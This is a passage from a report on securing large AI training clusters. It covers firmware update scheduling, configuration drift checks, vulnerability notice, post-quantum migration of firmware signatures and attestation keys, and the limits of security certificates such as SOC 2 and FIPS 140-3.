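The calculation is different for a laboratory running one training job on 9,600 GPUs with 400 spares. It could update the spares, swap them in for 400 working GPUs, update those, and repeat this for 24 swaps in all. If the job takes 20 minutes to restart after each swap, it loses eight hours in total. Stopping the job once to update everything together would lose about six. Swapping loses less time only if a restart takes less than about 15 minutes.

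Better recovery software could shorten the restarts. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving servers recompute only the lost part of a training step, without going back to a checkpoint. A laboratory that prefers to stop the whole cluster for an update should still test the firmware on its spares for a few days first, because a bad update would otherwise disable every server at once.

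### Leaving room for later changes

A builder can make all of this easier by ordering spare capacity. On the illustrative $10 billion cluster, a 4% reserve costs $400 million, a lot to spend on easier updates alone, but the operator needs spare servers anyway to replace those that fail. Until then, the spares can run small jobs that tolerate interruption. The management servers and network controllers also need spares, so that staff can update one while another does its work.

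A cluster that passed every test in January may fail them in June because its settings have changed, a problem engineers call drift. A program can check the cluster's settings against the approved ones each day, including firmware versions, BMC accounts, partition membership and the modes of the DPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA recommends watching BMCs for changes in firmware, configuration and login behaviour. The SL5 draft also requires continuous attestation to produce logs that reveal any tampering.

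The checking program should be able to read settings but not change them, because it connects to everything. It should also take its approved values from a different system than the one that applies them. Otherwise, one wrong entry could be applied and also pass the check. Staff can test the program by making a small unauthorised change each month and timing how long the alarm takes.

Early notice of a flaw gives an operator time to test a fix before attackers read about the flaw. NVIDIA runs a programme that gives members this notice, and Nanos and colleagues advise neoclouds to join. They also quote Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". If one company finds a flaw with a model, anyone else with that model can find it too. Early notice is still useful, but the operator should start work the day it arrives,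 because attackers may already know about the flaw.

An operator can also pay outsiders to report flaws in its own service. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud that does so, Together.

### Signature algorithms fixed in hardware

Some parts of a cluster cannot take the update they need. This problem became more pressing on 2 December 2026, when the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of algorithms designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

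The two companies have not named the algorithms. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. But they have brought forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all rent out GPUs, also support a faster switch, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

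Firmware signatures are the hardest part to change. Secure boot depends on a public key in the hardware, and it works only while nobody can calculate the matching private key. An attacker who calculated it could sign malicious firmware that every device with that public key would accept. The maker could not fix this with another update, because the devices could not tell the maker's signature from the attacker's.

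Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, suggested the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for this danger. In the better-known danger, spies record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. An operator can limit that one by changing its encryption soon, but a chip with a fixed algorithm stays at risk until someone removes it.

Attestation has the same weakness, because someone who worked out a device's signing key could forge its reports.

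| Use of public-key cryptography | Can the operator change the algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Logins, web services and ordinary links between servers | Usually, with a software update |
| Certificates that identify servers and staff | Yes, after setting up new authorities to issue them |
| Signatures on the laboratory's own programs | Yes, if the devices that check them support the new algorithm |
| Encryption devices between sites | Only if the maker provides an update and the device has enough memory and processing power |
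| The device key that signs attestation reports | Only if the maker designed the device to hold a new kind of key |
| The first firmware check after power-on | Only if the maker built an alternative into the hardware |

The NSA press release in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* warns that hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase and that some equipment will need replacing, but it does not name any accelerators or servers that can change their algorithms. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to check firmware with keys embedded at manufacture but has no post-quantum rule, so a chip could meet the draft and still be stuck with an algorithm that later fails.

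A buyer therefore has to get written answers from each maker on which algorithm checks the first piece of firmware, whether the hardware already contains another, who can switch between them, and whether the attestation key can change too. The answers have to cover the main processor, BMC, DPU and network cards as well as the accelerator. The best proof is a demonstration during acceptance tests. The supplier switches one device to the new algorithm, and the buyer confirms that it then rejects firmware signed the old way, because a device that still accepts the old signatures is no safer than before.

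Supporting one new algorithm may not be enough. Anthropic also published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method does not break either standard in practice, but that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. This is a good argument for crypto agility, which NIST defines as the ability to replace algorithms, including those in hardware and firmware, while keeping systems secure and running.

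For firmware, a chip could support ML-DSA together with an older method called LMS, which relies only on hash functions. Each LMS private key can make a limited number of signatures, and reusing part of the key can let an attacker forge one. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware versions a year can work within these limits, but a GPU that signs attestation reports all day could not easily do so and needs a different algorithm. Post-quantum signatures are also large. A signature from the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common older type, which is one reason the NSA tells buyers to leave spare memory.

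From 1 January 2027, buyers of new US national security systems must choose quantum-resistant algorithms. Federal agencies must complete the switch by 2030, a deadline brought forward from 2035. A private laboratory need not follow either rule, but a server it buys in early 2027 and keeps for five years will still be running in 2032. Requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in its next purchase contract would cost the laboratory far less than replacing the servers early.

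Trying to do everything at once could cause outages. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that completing all the steps takes months to years and that some must happen in order. For example, an operator cannot issue new certificates before it has set up the authorities that sign them. Only 16 post-quantum implementations had been certified under the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard by September. The SL5 draft calls for both encryption devices on each link between sites to have at least Level 3 certification under that standard, so a laboratory that also wants post-quantum devices may have very few to choose from.

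An operator with chips it cannot update should first make it harder to deliver forged firmware to them. Isolated management networks help, as does a separate security chip that checks the firmware with a newer algorithm before the server starts. The operator can then replace hardware in order of importance, beginning with the machines that hold encryption keys and run the verifier, and leaving servers that run public models until their normal replacement date.

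### What certificates cover

A customer would find it easier to trust an independent certificate than to run all these tests itself. But Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centres still lacked established security standards of their own, so auditors have no specific standard to certify them against. Providers instead offer general certificates, each covering part of the problem.

| Certificate or rating | What outsiders examine | What it leaves out |
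|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls meet broad criteria for security | Whether they would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether a company manages its security risks systematically | Technical tests of a particular cluster |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's controls | Rules written for model weights and accelerators |
| FIPS 140-3 | Whether a cryptographic component works as the standard requires | The rest of the machine |
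| ClusterMAX, from SemiAnalysis | Performance, reliability and security, through tests from a customer's account and interviews | Direct tests of systems that customers cannot reach |

A certificate for one part of a company's service may not cover another. Nanos and colleagues gave Microsoft's Azure a Gold rating, yet some of the Azure environments they tested had an NVIDIA driver older than the minimum safe version. A customer should check that the certificate covers the building and the type of cluster it plans to rent, including the back-end and management networks.

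Certificates also go out of date. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits record a single point in time, while AI systems change constantly. They recommend "verification by design", in which the builder includes continuous monitoring from the start and can show customers current results. Those results come from the operator's own equipment, so an outsider still has to check that the equipment measures what the operator claims.

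No outside body certifies the highest level either. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's approval of its own protected rooms gives meaningful assurance. A provider that advertises "SL4" or "SL5" protection is therefore describing its own judgement. The customer should ask who last ran the four tests, when, on which cluster, and what they found.
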